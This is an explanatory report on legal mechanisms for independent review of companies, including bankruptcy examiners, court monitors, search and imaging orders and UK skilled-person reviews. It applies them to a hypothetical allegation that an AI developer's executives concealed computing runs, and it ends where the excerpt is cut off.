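On 5 May 2026, Judge Julien Neals appointed three discovery masters for the government's antitrust case against Apple and a related consumer case, according to MLex's *Special masters assigned in US DOJ, consumers' antitrust cases against Apple* (2026). He cited the complexity of the cases and the court's congested docket. The Supreme Court had rejected much the same reasons in *La Buy*, but the master in that case was to hear the trial, while Neals needed help with pretrial work.

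Discovery masters can make important decisions about evidence. Jose Linares, a retired federal judge serving as discovery master in the government's antitrust case against Apple, ruled that the company could seek documents from 14 federal agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency. 9to5Mac's *Apple wins discovery fight over federal agency documents in DOJ antitrust case* reports that the agencies can still withhold privileged documents if they list them, and that Linares may review disputed ones privately. Law360's *DOJ Can't Get Rethink On Apple Peek Into Fed Phone-Buying* reports that he later refused to reconsider. Judges also appoint masters to hold seized material while the parties argue over who may read it.

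### The request for OpenAI's source code

Even in a lawsuit, a court may refuse access to an AI developer's code. Elon Musk's companies X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI over the deal that put ChatGPT into the iPhone's operating system, arguing that it unfairly shut out xAI's chatbot, Grok. They asked for OpenAI's source code to rebut any defence that Apple could not feasibly have integrated Grok, or several chatbots at once.

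OpenAI replied that it had already supplied technical details of the interfaces through which the products connect. It also offered either to agree that neither side would rely on proprietary source code, or to give up any argument based on its own code that integration was infeasible. X and xAI rejected both offers.

In *X Corp. and X.AI LLC v. Apple Inc., et al* (2026), Magistrate Judge Hal Ray of the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas denied the request. Under the federal rules, a party can demand evidence only if it is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. Proportionality depends on factors including the importance of the issues, the cost, and how easily each side can get the information elsewhere.

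Ray found that the code was not relevant because the case was about whether Apple had unlawfully excluded Grok. Ray would have refused the request even if the code had been relevant, because a party seeking such sensitive material must first show that it tried to get the information it needs without it, and X and xAI had not done so. This is a significant extra requirement, since normally the side resisting a request has to show why it is improper.

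The order does not bind other courts, and Ray was considering a competitor's request for what the order calls "unfettered access". A neutral reviewer like Hollaar would have reduced the risk of a rival learning OpenAI's secrets, but would not have made the code relevant.

The court later faced a simpler confidentiality problem in the same lawsuit. Musk's company, by then called SpaceXAI, settled with Apple but kept suing OpenAI, which demanded to see the settlement. Law360's *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms* reports that a judge ordered the parties to supply a copy for private review. The court then found the settlement irrelevant to the claims against OpenAI and did not let OpenAI see it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*. Few judges could review a developer's scheduling logs without help, as they can a contract.

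An attorney general pursuing the engineer's allegation would have a better argument on relevance than X and xAI had, because the scheduling and access records bear directly on the alleged runs. The company also holds most of the evidence, which would count in favour of access when a court weighed proportionality. But a judge who followed Ray's approach would probably ask why the attorney general needed the model's weights or the whole codebase before trying the cloud provider's billing records, the logs for particular dates and interviews with staff.

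The attorney general would also have to sue first. Rule 53 applies only to civil cases in federal court, and a state court would use its own rules, but either court would need a case before it. A complaint based on a few screenshots might not survive a motion to dismiss. Filing it would also normally make the accusation public before any reviewer had looked at the company's logs.

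## Bankruptcy examiners

In a Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a judge may have to order an investigation of a company, even without evidence of wrongdoing, if the company has enough debt and someone with a stake in the case asks for one.

A company in Chapter 11 normally keeps its managers, who may have caused its failure and may want to hide how. The judge can appoint a trustee to run the company instead, but only if someone shows good cause, such as fraud, or shows that the change would serve the creditors and owners. A less drastic option is to leave the managers in place and appoint an examiner to investigate them.

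### Two routes to an appointment

Section 1104(c) of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code provides two ways to have an examiner appointed. Both start with a request from a "party in interest", such as a creditor or shareholder, or from the United States trustee, the federal official who oversees bankruptcies. The request must come before the judge confirms a reorganisation plan, and the judge must hold a hearing.

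Under the first route, the judge appoints an examiner if that would serve the interests of the creditors, the shareholders and the estate, meaning the company's property. Under the second, the judge must appoint one if the company's "fixed, liquidated, unsecured debts" exceed $5 million. These are debts that the company definitely owes, in a known amount, with no collateral behind them. Debts for goods, services or taxes and debts to insiders do not count.

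Congress set the $5 million figure in 1978 and has never raised it, so inflation has made the threshold much easier to meet. The Senate had wanted a harsher rule, under which a public company with $5 million in liabilities and 1,000 investors would automatically get a trustee. The House wanted judges to weigh the need for an investigation against its cost. The final law kept the Senate's number but used it to trigger the appointment of an examiner rather than a trustee.

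The second route is unusual among interim reviews because the judge does not have to decide whether an allegation is plausible. Engoron needed strong evidence of fraud before he appointed a monitor at the Trump company. A bankruptcy judge needs only a request and a balance sheet, so the engineer's screenshots would be more evidence than required, and the appointment does not imply guilt.

The examiner investigates the company's conduct, finances and operations, unless the judge narrows the task. The examiner relies on the judge to compel documents and testimony, which the judge can order almost anyone to supply under Rule 2004 of the bankruptcy rules. The examiner must file a report that includes any facts about fraud, dishonesty, incompetence or mismanagement and any legal claims the company could bring. The report is public unless the court seals it.

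According to *Great Debates*, conference materials for bankruptcy lawyers (Gensburg, Irving and colleagues, 2024), nobody can use an examiner's report as evidence. A creditor who sues because of something in the report has to prove the facts again.

### The refusal to appoint an examiner for FTX

The crypto exchange FTX collapsed over eight days in November 2022, as customers rushed to withdraw billions of dollars. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had diverted customers' money to his hedge fund, Alameda Research. On 11 November he handed control to John Ray, a specialist in failed companies, who put FTX into bankruptcy the same day. Ray found no reliable financial records and no accurate list of the company's bank accounts. Supervisors had approved payments by replying with emojis in an online chat.

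The United States trustee asked for an examiner on 1 December. FTX, its official creditors' committee and the liquidators of its Bahamian subsidiary all objected. They argued that an examiner would repeat their work at the creditors' expense, make it harder to stabilise the company and endanger the codes that controlled its cryptocurrency. An AI developer could make a similar security argument about its model weights.

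Judge John Dorsey refused the request in February 2023. He agreed that an examiner would duplicate investigations by Ray, the creditors' committee and several federal agencies, Fortune (2024) reported. He also considered Ray "completely independent" of FTX's founders. According to PYMNTS's *Independent Examiner Too Expensive, Rules FTX Crypto Judge*, Dorsey expected an examiner to cost at least tens of millions of dollars, and probably more than $100 million.

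FTX's debts were far above the threshold, so Dorsey needed a legal reason to refuse to appoint an examiner. He relied on the phrase "such an investigation of the debtor as is appropriate", reasoning that he did not have to appoint one if no investigation was appropriate.

### The Third Circuit's ruling

The US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, which hears appeals from Delaware, reversed Dorsey's decision on 19 January 2024. Judge Restrepo wrote the opinion for a unanimous three-judge panel, and Gensburg and colleagues reprint it in full.

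Restrepo began with the words "the court shall order the appointment of an examiner". He read "shall" as a command, and "as is appropriate" as describing the investigation rather than the decision to have one. Congress would have written "if appropriate" to give judges a choice. Dorsey's reading would also have made the second route pointless, because a judge could already weigh everyone's interests under the first. The law's sponsors had told Congress in 1978 that large cases would get an examiner automatically. Another appeals court had reached the same result in the drugstore chain Revco's case in 1990, as McDermott's *Third Circuit Mandates Appointment of Examiner in FTX Bankruptcy* notes.

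The judge still controls the scope, length and cost of the investigation, and can approve the company's reorganisation without waiting for the report.

Restrepo also explained why Ray's own investigation could not replace an examiner's. An examiner must be "disinterested", which rules out creditors, shareholders, insiders, anyone who was a director, officer or employee in the two years before the bankruptcy, and anyone with a materially conflicting interest. An examiner also cannot later serve as the company's trustee or the trustee's lawyer, and so cannot profit from the results. A company investigating itself cannot be disinterested, and neither the company nor its creditors' committee has to publish its findings.

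The court was particularly concerned about Sullivan & Cromwell, the law firm running FTX's bankruptcy, because it had also advised FTX before the collapse. Jonathan Lipson, the bankruptcy scholar who wrote the Temple Law School article on the case, says the firm had handled about 20 matters for FTX and had done some work for Bankman-Fried personally. The firm had also recruited Ray. If its lawyers had known of the fraud and done nothing, FTX might have had a claim against the firm that was leading its investigation. Lipson was not neutral, since he argued the appeal for a group of law professors who supported the United States trustee.

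### What the FTX examiner reported

The United States trustee chose Robert Cleary, a former federal prosecutor, as examiner. Dorsey approved him on 20 March 2024, 16 months after FTX entered bankruptcy and four months after a jury convicted Bankman-Fried. This was too late for an interim review of the main fraud, but the questions about Sullivan & Cromwell were still open.

Dorsey also kept the job narrow. Cleary was to summarise other people's investigations and recommend any further ones. He also had to report whether Dorsey had been right to approve Sullivan & Cromwell, and whether the existing investigations had adequately addressed fraud by employees and FTX's use of its own crypto token to inflate its value.

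Cleary delivered the 210-page *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (2024) two months later. He generally did not interview witnesses to the events or reread original documents that other investigators had already reviewed. He relied heavily on memos and briefings from three law firms: Sullivan & Cromwell itself, the creditors' lawyers at Paul Hastings, and Quinn Emanuel, which FTX had hired for matters where Sullivan & Cromwell might have a conflict. The firms withheld a few items, for reasons Cleary considered good.

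Cleary found no error in Dorsey's approval of Sullivan & Cromwell. Dorsey had not been given some relevant facts, but none suggested that the firm had a disqualifying conflict. For example, four days before the bankruptcy, a partner at the firm had assured another company's lawyer that FTX was "rock solid". The partner said he learned of FTX's financial trouble only the next morning, and Cleary saw no evidence to the contrary.

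Cleary also relayed Quinn Emanuel's findings on how FTX treated insiders who complained. FTX had settled with seven whistleblowers for more than $25 million in total, and its lawyers had not properly investigated their claims. After one executive wrote to Bankman-Fried and others with concerns about the company, a senior company lawyer suggested that he apologise. The executive resigned in September 2022 with a settlement worth more than $16 million. Another whistleblower had correctly alleged that FTX was mixing customers' money with its own. An independent reviewer might have confirmed that before customers lost access to their accounts, but no bankruptcy judge had authority over FTX at the time.

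Cleary recommended three further investigations, into Sullivan & Cromwell's work on Bankman-Fried's purchase of shares in the trading company Robinhood, possible claims over FTX's purchase of the derivatives exchange LedgerX, and shortfalls in the accounts of FTX's American exchange. He estimated that they would take ten weeks and cost at most $2.4 million. Octus (2024) reported that nobody objected and the court authorised the work.

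According to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Examiner Clears Sullivan & Cromwell in Robinhood Shares Deal* (2024), he cleared the law firm again that September, concluding that it had no conflict over the Robinhood purchase and had not ignored red flags. He also thought FTX probably had no claims that would undo the LedgerX deal, although FTX had paid $300 million for the business and sold it for $50 million.

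The $2.4 million limit covered only the second phase, and Cleary could work cheaply because others had already done most of the investigating at the creditors' expense. The limit was far below the nearly $948 million that professional firms had received from FTX's bankruptcy by early January 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *FTX's $950 Million Bankruptcy Fees Among Costliest Since Lehman*, 2025). It was also far below Dorsey's estimate of $100 million, but that estimate may have been right for an investigation starting from scratch.

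Relying on that work also made the examination less independent. The appeals court wanted an outsider partly because of doubts about Sullivan & Cromwell, yet much of Cleary's material came from that firm or from another that FTX had hired. He read some of the original emails about Sullivan & Cromwell, and his conclusions may well be correct, but someone who already distrusted the lawyers would still have had reason to want more independent evidence.

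### Lehman Brothers and Repo 105

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy in September 2008 with $639 billion in assets, the largest bankruptcy in US history. In January 2009, the court approved Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor who chaired the law firm Jenner & Block, as examiner. His team reviewed millions of documents and interviewed more than 250 people. The report became public in March 2010 and was about 2,200 pages long. The investigation cost Lehman's estate more than $30 million.

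Its best-known discovery was an accounting device called Repo 105. Banks often raise cash for a few days through a repurchase agreement, or repo, in which they hand over securities and promise to buy them back. Accountants normally treat this as a loan, so the securities and the debt both stay on the bank's balance sheet. Lehman handed over securities worth at least 105% of the cash it received and recorded the deal as a sale. Just before a quarter ended, it used the cash to pay off other debts, so it reported fewer assets and less borrowing. A few days later it borrowed again and bought the securities back. In the second quarter of 2008 it temporarily removed about $50 billion from its balance sheet this way, without telling investors.

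In May 2008, four months before Lehman failed, Matthew Lee, a senior vice president at the bank, wrote to managers alleging accounting improprieties. In June he told Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, about the Repo 105 deals. The auditor met the board's audit committee the next day but did not mention the deals.

Valukas concluded that there were "colorable" claims against Ernst & Young, Lehman's former chief executive and three former finance chiefs. This meant he had seen enough evidence for a plausible lawsuit. He left the courts to decide who was liable.

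New York's attorney general sued Ernst & Young in December 2010, and the firm settled for $10 million in 2015 without admitting wrongdoing. It also paid $99 million to settle with investors, and insurers paid $90 million on behalf of Lehman's former executives and directors. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, brought no case against the executives, and nobody went to prison. The public learned how Lehman had disguised its debts, but the legal consequences were modest for a bank of that size.

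### How often judges appoint examiners

Lehman is an exception, because few bankruptcies get an examiner. Lipson and Christopher Fiore Marotta studied 1,225 Chapter 11 cases from 1991 to 2010. Someone asked for an examiner in 104 of them (8.5%), and judges appointed examiners in 48 (just under 4%). Lipson reports in the Temple Law School article that examiners were rare regardless of a company's size or the court it used, and that Delaware's judges particularly resisted requests.

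Judging by these numbers, the duty to appoint an examiner seems to have had little force in practice. In most cases nobody asked for one. When someone did, judges appointed an examiner less than half the time, although some of those companies may have been below the debt threshold. Examiners were more common after huge, sudden failures involving serious misconduct, such as those of Enron and WorldCom. It is hard to measure whether examiners improve results, because the cases that had one were often unusually bad to begin with.

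### The threat of an examiner

Critics of the FTX ruling worry that a creditor who wants a larger payment will threaten to demand an examiner, and that the company may pay to avoid the expense and delay. The law firm Mintz (2024) pointed out that parties in Chapter 11 already seek leverage by demanding evidence and fighting over routine matters. Analysts at Reorg (2024) complained that the Third Circuit had dismissed the practical problems in a footnote.

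In that footnote, Restrepo wrote that the United States trustee had filed fewer than ten requests for examiners in the 2022 financial year. The government had also told the court that there had been no sign of "fallout" from the Revco ruling in more than thirty years. FTX offered no evidence that creditors would abuse the power.

A year after the decision, Curtin and McManus (2025), in *'FTX' One Year Later*, saw "indications" that parties might be using the threat of an examiner as leverage. This is the impression of two practising lawyers. Better evidence would be hard to collect because when the threat works, the parties settle privately and nobody requests an examiner, so the case doesn't show up in court records. Judges can weaken the threat by setting a small budget, as the FTX examination showed, but this also limits what the examiner can discover.

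The complaint that an examiner duplicates other investigations is weaker when the existing investigators have something to hide. It would be strongest if a prosecutor and a law firm with no conflict of interest had already read the same records.

### Examiners outside bankruptcy

Several features of bankruptcy examinations could work at a solvent company. An authority could choose a reviewer with no financial interest in the company, bar the reviewer from profiting from the results, and set the scope and budget in advance. The managers could stay in their jobs during the review.

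A legislature could also copy the threshold, perhaps using a company's revenue or computing power instead of its debts. A review would then carry less stigma, because no one would have to decide that the company looked guilty. But the law would have to restrict who could request one. Creditors have some reason not to request a pointless examination, since its cost comes out of the money they hope to recover, but a competitor or a hostile official would have no such reason.

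Other features depend on bankruptcy, which gives the court authority over the company and lets the estate's money pay for the examiner. A failed company also has less to lose from a public report than an AI developer, which has valuable secrets and customers who could leave.

FTX's investigators also had the advantage of new management. Ray had replaced Bankman-Fried and wanted to recover money from the people responsible. When investigators learned that a former company lawyer had deleted files and the messaging app Signal from his work laptop, they recovered some of the messages. In the engineer's case, the two executives would still be in charge.

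## Orders for review before wrongdoing is proved

Judges usually want strong evidence against a solvent company before they send in an outsider ahead of trial. Financial regulators in Britain need much less evidence, because the firms they supervise have accepted inspection as a condition of doing business.

### The test for a preliminary injunction

The federal test for a preliminary injunction comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), in which environmental groups tried to restrict the US Navy's sonar training because it might harm whales. The Supreme Court said that anyone seeking an injunction must show that they will probably win the case, that they will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours them, and that the order is in the public interest. Harm is irreparable if money paid later cannot put it right, and a mere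 possibility of such harm is not enough. In 2024, in a dispute between Starbucks and the National Labor Relations Board, the Court held that a federal agency must pass the same test unless Congress has clearly said otherwise.

New York's ordinary test is similar, but a public authority enforcing the law does not have to show irreparable harm. In the Trump case, the defendants argued that they could not have defrauded anyone because they had made every loan payment on time for ten years. Engoron replied that the attorney general needed to show only that she would probably win and that the balance of hardship favoured an order.

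Even the easier test works poorly when nobody outside the company can check the allegation. An authority that has only an insider's account will probably fail the test, although it needs a reviewer more than an authority that can already show it will probably win.

### The monitor at the Trump Organization

Engoron heard argument on 3 November 2022 and ruled the same day. The evidence showed that Trump had for years represented his Trump Tower apartment as 30,000 square feet, when it measured 10,996. An appraiser had valued 12 rent-stabilised apartments in another building at $750,000 in total, but Trump's statements listed them at $50 million. Trump had also invoked his right against self-incrimination more than 400 times in sworn questioning before the suit, and a judge in a civil case may hold that against a defendant.

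The attorney general also had evidence that the company was restructuring to put assets out of her reach, according to JURIST's *NY appellate judge denies Trump request to stop installation of watchdog* (2022). The defendants asked an appeals court to suspend the order, and the court refused within a week.

The defendants had complained that a monitor would amount to nationalising the business. Engoron answered that they were confusing a monitor, who only oversees a company, with a receiver, who takes control of it. Klasfeld reports in *Trump Must Pay $450m Civil Fraud Judgment* that the defendants had themselves nominated Barbara Jones as monitor.

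The company had to send Jones all financial disclosures it made to lenders, insurers or tax authorities, along with any unprivileged records she reasonably needed to check them. It also had to describe its whole corporate structure and give her 30 days' notice before restructuring or selling major assets. According to Law&Crime, a second order, on 17 November, required her to report any "unusual," "suspicious" or "fraudulent" activity. She could not block a disclosure, supervise daily business or investigate the company's accounts on her own initiative.

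Those limits restricted what Jones could conclude. In January 2024, after 14 months and a review of more than 3,000 documents, she told Engoron that she was "not in a position to conclude whether fraudulent activity occurred". She did report that the company had no ready list of its businesses, which numbered 521, and that some of its disclosures were incomplete, inconsistent or wrong. One budget for an office building on Wall Street overstated income by about $1.16 million because it left out a management fee. The company generally acknowledged the problems she raised and corrected several of them.

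Jones (2023) made her most useful discovery by requesting bank statements that the company had not volunteered. Under an agreed protocol, the company had to tell her about transfers of more than $5 million out of the trust that held the business. In the statements of 12 accounts, she found three such transfers, totalling about $40 million, that nobody had mentioned. The largest was $29 million to Trump, which she confirmed he had used to pay taxes. The others covered insurance premiums and a deposit in a lawyer's escrow account. The explanations were innocent, but a monitor who relied on the company's notices would not have known to ask for them.

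The defendants objected that they had paid Jones more than $2.6 million to find arithmetic errors and no fraud. That is a reasonable complaint about value for money, but the lack of fraud findings is weak evidence that the earlier statements were honest, because the company knew that Jones was watching. It had also stopped preparing the annual statements at the centre of the case, and was sending lenders a list of properties and debts with no estimated values.

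In his pre-trial ruling of September 2023, Engoron used one of Jones's earlier reports to justify starting to dissolve the company, according to ABC7's *Trump Organization monitor flags errors and financial misstatements ahead of ruling*. Two months later the defence tried to call her as a witness. Charalambous and Katersky (2024), in *Trump civil fraud case*, report that Engoron refused because the request came too late and because Jones and her staff were "arms of the court". He also worried that testifying could create a conflict that would force her to step down.

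The defendants could answer the monitor's reports in writing but could not question her about them at trial, as they could have questioned an expert appointed under Rule 706. Engoron had a practical reason, since a monitor who testifies for one side may find it hard to keep working with both. But if a judge may later rely on a reviewer's reports, the appointing order should specify how the company can challenge them.

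In February 2024, after the trial, Engoron found the defendants liable on further claims and extended the monitorship for at least three years. Jones now worked as a compliance monitor, and the company needed her approval before sending financial information to outsiders. After 19 months as monitor, she reported that the company was cooperating and recommended an accounting firm as the company's independent director of compliance, according to Law&Crime.

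An appeals court has so far kept the monitor in place. In March 2024 it suspended most of the judgment but not the monitorship, according to Just Security's *Clearinghouse New York Attorney General Corporate Fraud Case*. In August 2025 it cancelled the whole money award, about $464 million with interest, but again kept the monitor.

That second ruling gives monitors only limited support. The five judges split three ways. Moulton (2025), in *People v Trump*, wrote for himself and one colleague that Engoron had been right about the fraud and the need for monitoring. Two judges wanted a new trial and joined the order only so that the parties could appeal again. The fifth would have dismissed the case. The defendants had also never pursued an appeal against the November 2022 order, so the judges reviewed the monitor's role after trial, not the decision to appoint her before it.

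New York's highest court had not yet decided Trump's further appeal in November 2026, when 17 state attorneys general urged it to reject his arguments (Simpson, 2026, *17 State Attorneys General Urge NY Court to Uphold Business Fraud Suit*).

### English search orders

The Trump Organization had three weeks' warning that the attorney general wanted a monitor, whereas an English court can let a claimant's lawyers arrive at a company's premises unannounced.

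The power was formerly called the Anton Piller order, after *Anton Piller KG v Manufacturing Processes Ltd* (1976). Piller, a German manufacturer of electrical equipment, learned from two managers at its English agent that the agent was secretly passing its confidential designs to competitors. The case began much as the engineer's allegation does, although the managers still worked for the agent and had documents to support their story. Piller feared that the agent would destroy the evidence if it heard about a lawsuit, so it asked the court for an order without telling the agent.

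The Court of Appeal agreed. *Search Orders* (Lambert, 2020) explains that the claimant's lawyers could enter only if the defendant gave permission. But a defendant who refuses disobeys the court and risks punishment for contempt.

Lord Justice Ormrod set three conditions:

- the claimant's case must look extremely strong on the evidence so far;
- the actual or potential damage to the claimant must be very serious; and
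- there must be clear evidence that the defendant has incriminating material, and a real possibility that the defendant will destroy it before the court can hear both sides.

Later judges added that the harm the search does to the defendant must not be out of proportion to its purpose.

At first, the claimant's own solicitors ran the search. In *Columbia Picture Industries v Robinson* (1986), film companies had searched the premises of a man they accused of selling pirated videos. The judge agreed that he had sold them, but still ordered the companies to pay £10,000 because their solicitors had left important facts out of the application and taken material that the order did not cover. In 1992 another judge, Sir Donald Nicholls, criticised a search team that had arrived at 7:15 in the morning at the home of a woman alone with her children. He suggested that an experienced solicitor from a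 different firm should oversee such searches.

Courts now normally require this supervising solicitor. The solicitor serves the order, explains it in everyday language and tells the people there that they can take legal advice and ask the court to change or cancel it. They normally have up to two hours to get that advice before the search starts. The solicitor then watches the search, checks the list of what the team takes and writes a report that goes to the court. The solicitor is responsible for keeping the search within the order but does not decide what the documents prove.

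### Copying first and reading later

A team searching paper files could carry away only so many boxes, whereas a forensic expert can copy every email, contract and family photograph on a computer in one visit.

In *TBD v Simons*, the company TBD accused a former employee, Andrew Simons, of giving its trade secrets to a competitor, G2A. TBD obtained a search order, and experts copied the data on the defendants' devices. TBD's side then ran keyword searches on the copies without the defendants' agreement or a court order, as Addleshaw Goddard's *TBD (Owen Holland) Ltd v Simons and others [2020] EWCA Civ 1182* describes.

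In the Court of Appeal case *TBD (Owen Holland) Limited v Simons* (2020), Lord Justice Arnold ruled that a search order exists to preserve evidence and does not entitle the claimant to read it early. The claimant normally reads it later, when each side discloses its relevant documents under the court's supervision. Charles Russell Speechlys' *Search and deploy* warns that a claimant who ignores this difference may have its claim thrown out.

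Arnold also gave guidance on imaging orders, a milder measure that lets forensic experts copy the storage on a defendant's devices if there is substantial evidence that someone might otherwise destroy the data. The main weakness, according to Serle Court's *Judgment in TBD (Owen Holland) Ltd v Simons [2020] EWCA Civ 1182*, is that the copying cannot separate relevant files from irrelevant or legally privileged ones. The expert therefore keeps the copy, and ordinarily nobody searches it until the court has heard from both sides. The parties then agree on a search method, or the court approves one, including the keywords and who sees the results first.

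According to Clarke Willmott's *Imaging orders*, judges should now order a full search only when an imaging order would not be enough. Outer Temple Chambers' *Accessing the Other Sides Computers* (2021) adds that courts rarely give anyone access to a complete hard drive and should make every expert who sees the devices promise confidentiality.

Separating the two steps makes the judge's first decision easier. On the first day, the judge only has to decide whether the records might disappear, and a mistake does limited damage if the copy stays sealed. The judge can make the harder decision, who may read the copy, after hearing from the company. In the engineer's case, an expert could copy the scheduling records and access logs before the company was due to delete them, without anyone yet having to decide whether the engineer was right.

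Copying has drawbacks too. A second set of an AI developer's confidential records gives thieves a second target, so the copy should include only the relevant logs and leave out the model's weights. An expert also cannot copy log entries that were never made. An imaging order is less intrusive than a search, but the claimant still needs real evidence of wrongdoing and of a risk that records will be destroyed. The amount of evidence required is not fully settled, and Smith (2025), in *Acasta European Insurance Company Ltd v Emmiera Group Ltd*, described the law on these orders as still developing.

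### Trade-secret seizures and the value of surprise

The closest American equivalent, under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, is narrower. A federal judge can order a seizure *ex parte* (without hearing from the other side) only in "extraordinary circumstances". The applicant must own a trade secret and show that it can probably prove a person took the secret by improper means. It must also show that the person has the secret, would hide or destroy it if warned, and would evade an ordinary injunction. The order must describe what officers may seize and where. An applicant who has publicised the request cannot get an order.

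Federal marshals or other law enforcement officers carry out the seizure, and the applicant may not take part. An independent technical expert can accompany the officers. The court keeps whatever they seize and holds a hearing within seven days. It can appoint a special master to separate the stolen secrets from everything else. Congress also had a different purpose, to stop a secret from spreading, whereas the English courts created search orders to save evidence for a trial.

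*Mission Capital Advisors v. Romaka* (2016) involved one of the first seizures under the act. A New York finance firm accused a former employee of downloading its client contacts. When he failed to appear at a hearing, the judge sent marshals to take the contact list from his computer. In *OOO Brunswick Rail Management v. Sultanov* (2017), a California judge refused a seizure because a simpler order would be enough. He told the defendant to bring the devices to the hearing and not to open or alter them before then.

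The Californian order preserved the evidence with the defendant's knowledge. Giving notice is fairer when it works, because the company can correct mistakes in the application, suggest a less disruptive way to copy the data and identify privileged files. Notice also helps with the most common threat to computer records, automatic deletion, because an honest company can switch it off. In the United States, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit already has a duty to keep relevant records, so even a letter from an attorney general may be enough.

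But a court that gives notice has to trust whoever controls the records not to alter them. In the engineer's case, the two executives might be the first to read the letter. Surprise matters much less once the records have been copied, because executives cannot alter data that an outsider already holds. A court could therefore order the copying without notice and still hear from the company before anyone inspects the copy.

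### Reviews that a UK regulator can order

Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the FCA require a report on a firm it supervises from a reviewer, known as a skilled person. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the financial soundness of banks and insurers, has the same power. Both can use it without a judge's approval and without a finding or allegation of wrongdoing.

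The firm normally knows about the review from the start, but the FCA sets its scope. The firm's staff and suppliers must give the skilled person reasonable help, but the law protects privileged communications with lawyers. A firm that thinks the demand is unlawful must seek judicial review, because the act gives it no special right of appeal. The law also restricts what the regulator may reveal about the firm, though someone leaked a skilled person's report on Royal Bank of Scotland.

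The FCA supervises tens of thousands of firms and uses the power sparingly. It reports that it commissioned 31 reviews in 2025/26, of which 12 concerned financial crime and one concerned technology and information management. The FCA contracted with the skilled person itself in five cases and let the firm do so in the other 26. It commissioned another eight reviews between April and June 2026, with the firm doing the contracting each time.

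The 19 reviews that finished in 2025/26 cost £47.6 million, an average of £2.5 million. A few large reviews probably raise that average. The FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026) lists one review of an insurance intermediary at £257,940 and two reviews of insurers at a combined £366,844.

Whistleblowers can prompt these reviews. In 2025/26, the FCA ordered one after insiders gave it information about the competence of a firm's leaders and the firm's compliance with rules on treating customers well. The firm then took steps to meet its obligations, according to an FCA summary republished by the trade body NPA. Of all the precedents, this is the closest to what the engineer wants, because the regulator had an allegation reviewed and got changes at the firm, and the summary does not name the firm.

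The case of the app-based bank Monzo shows that a review can come well before a finding. In 2020 the FCA required an independent review of Monzo's defences against financial crime and barred the bank from opening accounts for high-risk customers. The FCA did not announce a formal finding and a £21.1 million fine until July 2025. Monzo had accepted customers who gave implausible addresses, including 10 Downing Street, and had repeatedly broken the ban on high-risk accounts. The review let the FCA act on the bank's weaknesses about five years before it fined the bank, but did not make Monzo comply with the ban.

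### Punishment before judgment

The strongest objection to all these orders is that they hurt companies that may have done nothing wrong. A monitor costs millions, and a search can frighten staff and customers. Moulton counted the intrusion and expense of the Trump monitorship among its advantages, because they would deter other companies from fraud. That reasoning makes sense after a court has found wrongdoing, but before then a court should not burden a company that may be innocent in order to deter others.

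Courts offer three main protections, the first of which is financial compensation for the defendant. In English courts, a claimant who wants a search order normally has to give an undertaking in damages, a promise to compensate the defendant if the court later decides that the order caused a loss the claimant should bear. US federal courts usually require a bond for an injunction. The Defend Trade Secrets Act requires security for a seizure and lets victims of a wrongful or excessive seizure sue.

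This protection is weakest when the applicant is a public authority. Neither the US federal government nor, in its own courts, New York State has to post a bond. The UK Supreme Court held in *Financial Services Authority v Sinaloa Gold* (2013) that a regulator enforcing the law does not generally have to give an undertaking, partly because fear of having to pay might stop it from doing its job. A firm that gets a clean report from a skilled person still pays for the review. A legislature could fix this fairly cheaply by refunding the cost of reviews that find nothing.

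Courts also keep the orders narrow. Engoron required the Trump Organization to give notice of asset sales, but he did not freeze its property or interfere with its daily business. An outsider learns less under a narrow order. Jones, for example, could not say whether there had been fraud.

Finally, an order made without notice brings both sides back to court quickly, often within days, so the defendant can challenge the evidence and ask the judge to cancel the order. This protects a company much better if the search team has only copied the data and not yet read it, because a hearing cannot undo what the team has already learned.

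## Technical reviewers inside technology companies

Reviewers at software companies rarely have a test as simple as the one Barbara Jones had at the Trump Organization, where she could check the company's disclosures against its bank statements. The code they need to understand may run to millions of lines and change every day, and the people who know it best usually work for the company. An outsider has to read the software, run it or measure its effects to find out what it does, and this takes skilled engineers and often a lot of time.

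### Microsoft's technical committee

The 2002 antitrust judgment required Microsoft to document the protocols that Windows computers used to communicate with its servers. A protocol is a set of rules for what each message contains and in what order. With good documentation, rivals could build servers that worked properly with Windows. The technical committee's duties included checking whether the documentation was complete and correct.

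The committee began with three members. By 2006 it had 40 people, including staff, according to *Designing the Technical Committee for the United States v. Google* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They worked near Microsoft's offices in Bellevue, Washington, and Palo Alto, California, and had hired a general manager to run daily operations. They read source code, questioned employees and managers, and travelled to data centres to install software that monitored traffic. They also built tools to test Windows Vista and Internet Explorer 7 before Microsoft released them, when problems were still fairly cheap to fix.

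In 2005 a project called Troika began comparing the documentation with the messages that Windows computers and servers actually exchanged. It used parsers, programs that split a message into its parts according to written rules. If the documentation was right, a parser built from it should account for every part of a real message. This was a strong test because it did not depend on honest or well-informed answers from anyone at Microsoft.

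The committee logged each error as a "technical documentation issue" and set deadlines for Microsoft's response. In one early period, the deadlines were seven days for high-priority issues and 17 days for medium-priority ones. Microsoft began to respond faster and closed hundreds of outstanding issues.

Microsoft had expected to finish the documentation in nine months, but the work went on for years, with repeated extensions through 2011. The company had never systematically documented the technology, and some of the engineers who understood it had left. It admitted to the judge that it had drastically underestimated the "complexity, cost, and duration" of the work. The number of employees supporting the programme rose from 10 at the start to 800 by late 2008, partly because European regulators were making similar demands.

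The committee's engineers filled some of the gaps themselves by working out how parts of the software behaved and writing documentation, which Microsoft sometimes adopted without changes. This probably helped the companies waiting for the documentation, but it also meant the committee was checking work it had partly done itself.

A company can therefore be unable to explain its own systems even when it isn't hiding anything. An AI developer's engineers might not know why some computing jobs left no log entry, so a reviewer of the engineer's allegation should not treat a confused answer as proof of concealment.

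### Whether the judgment restored competition

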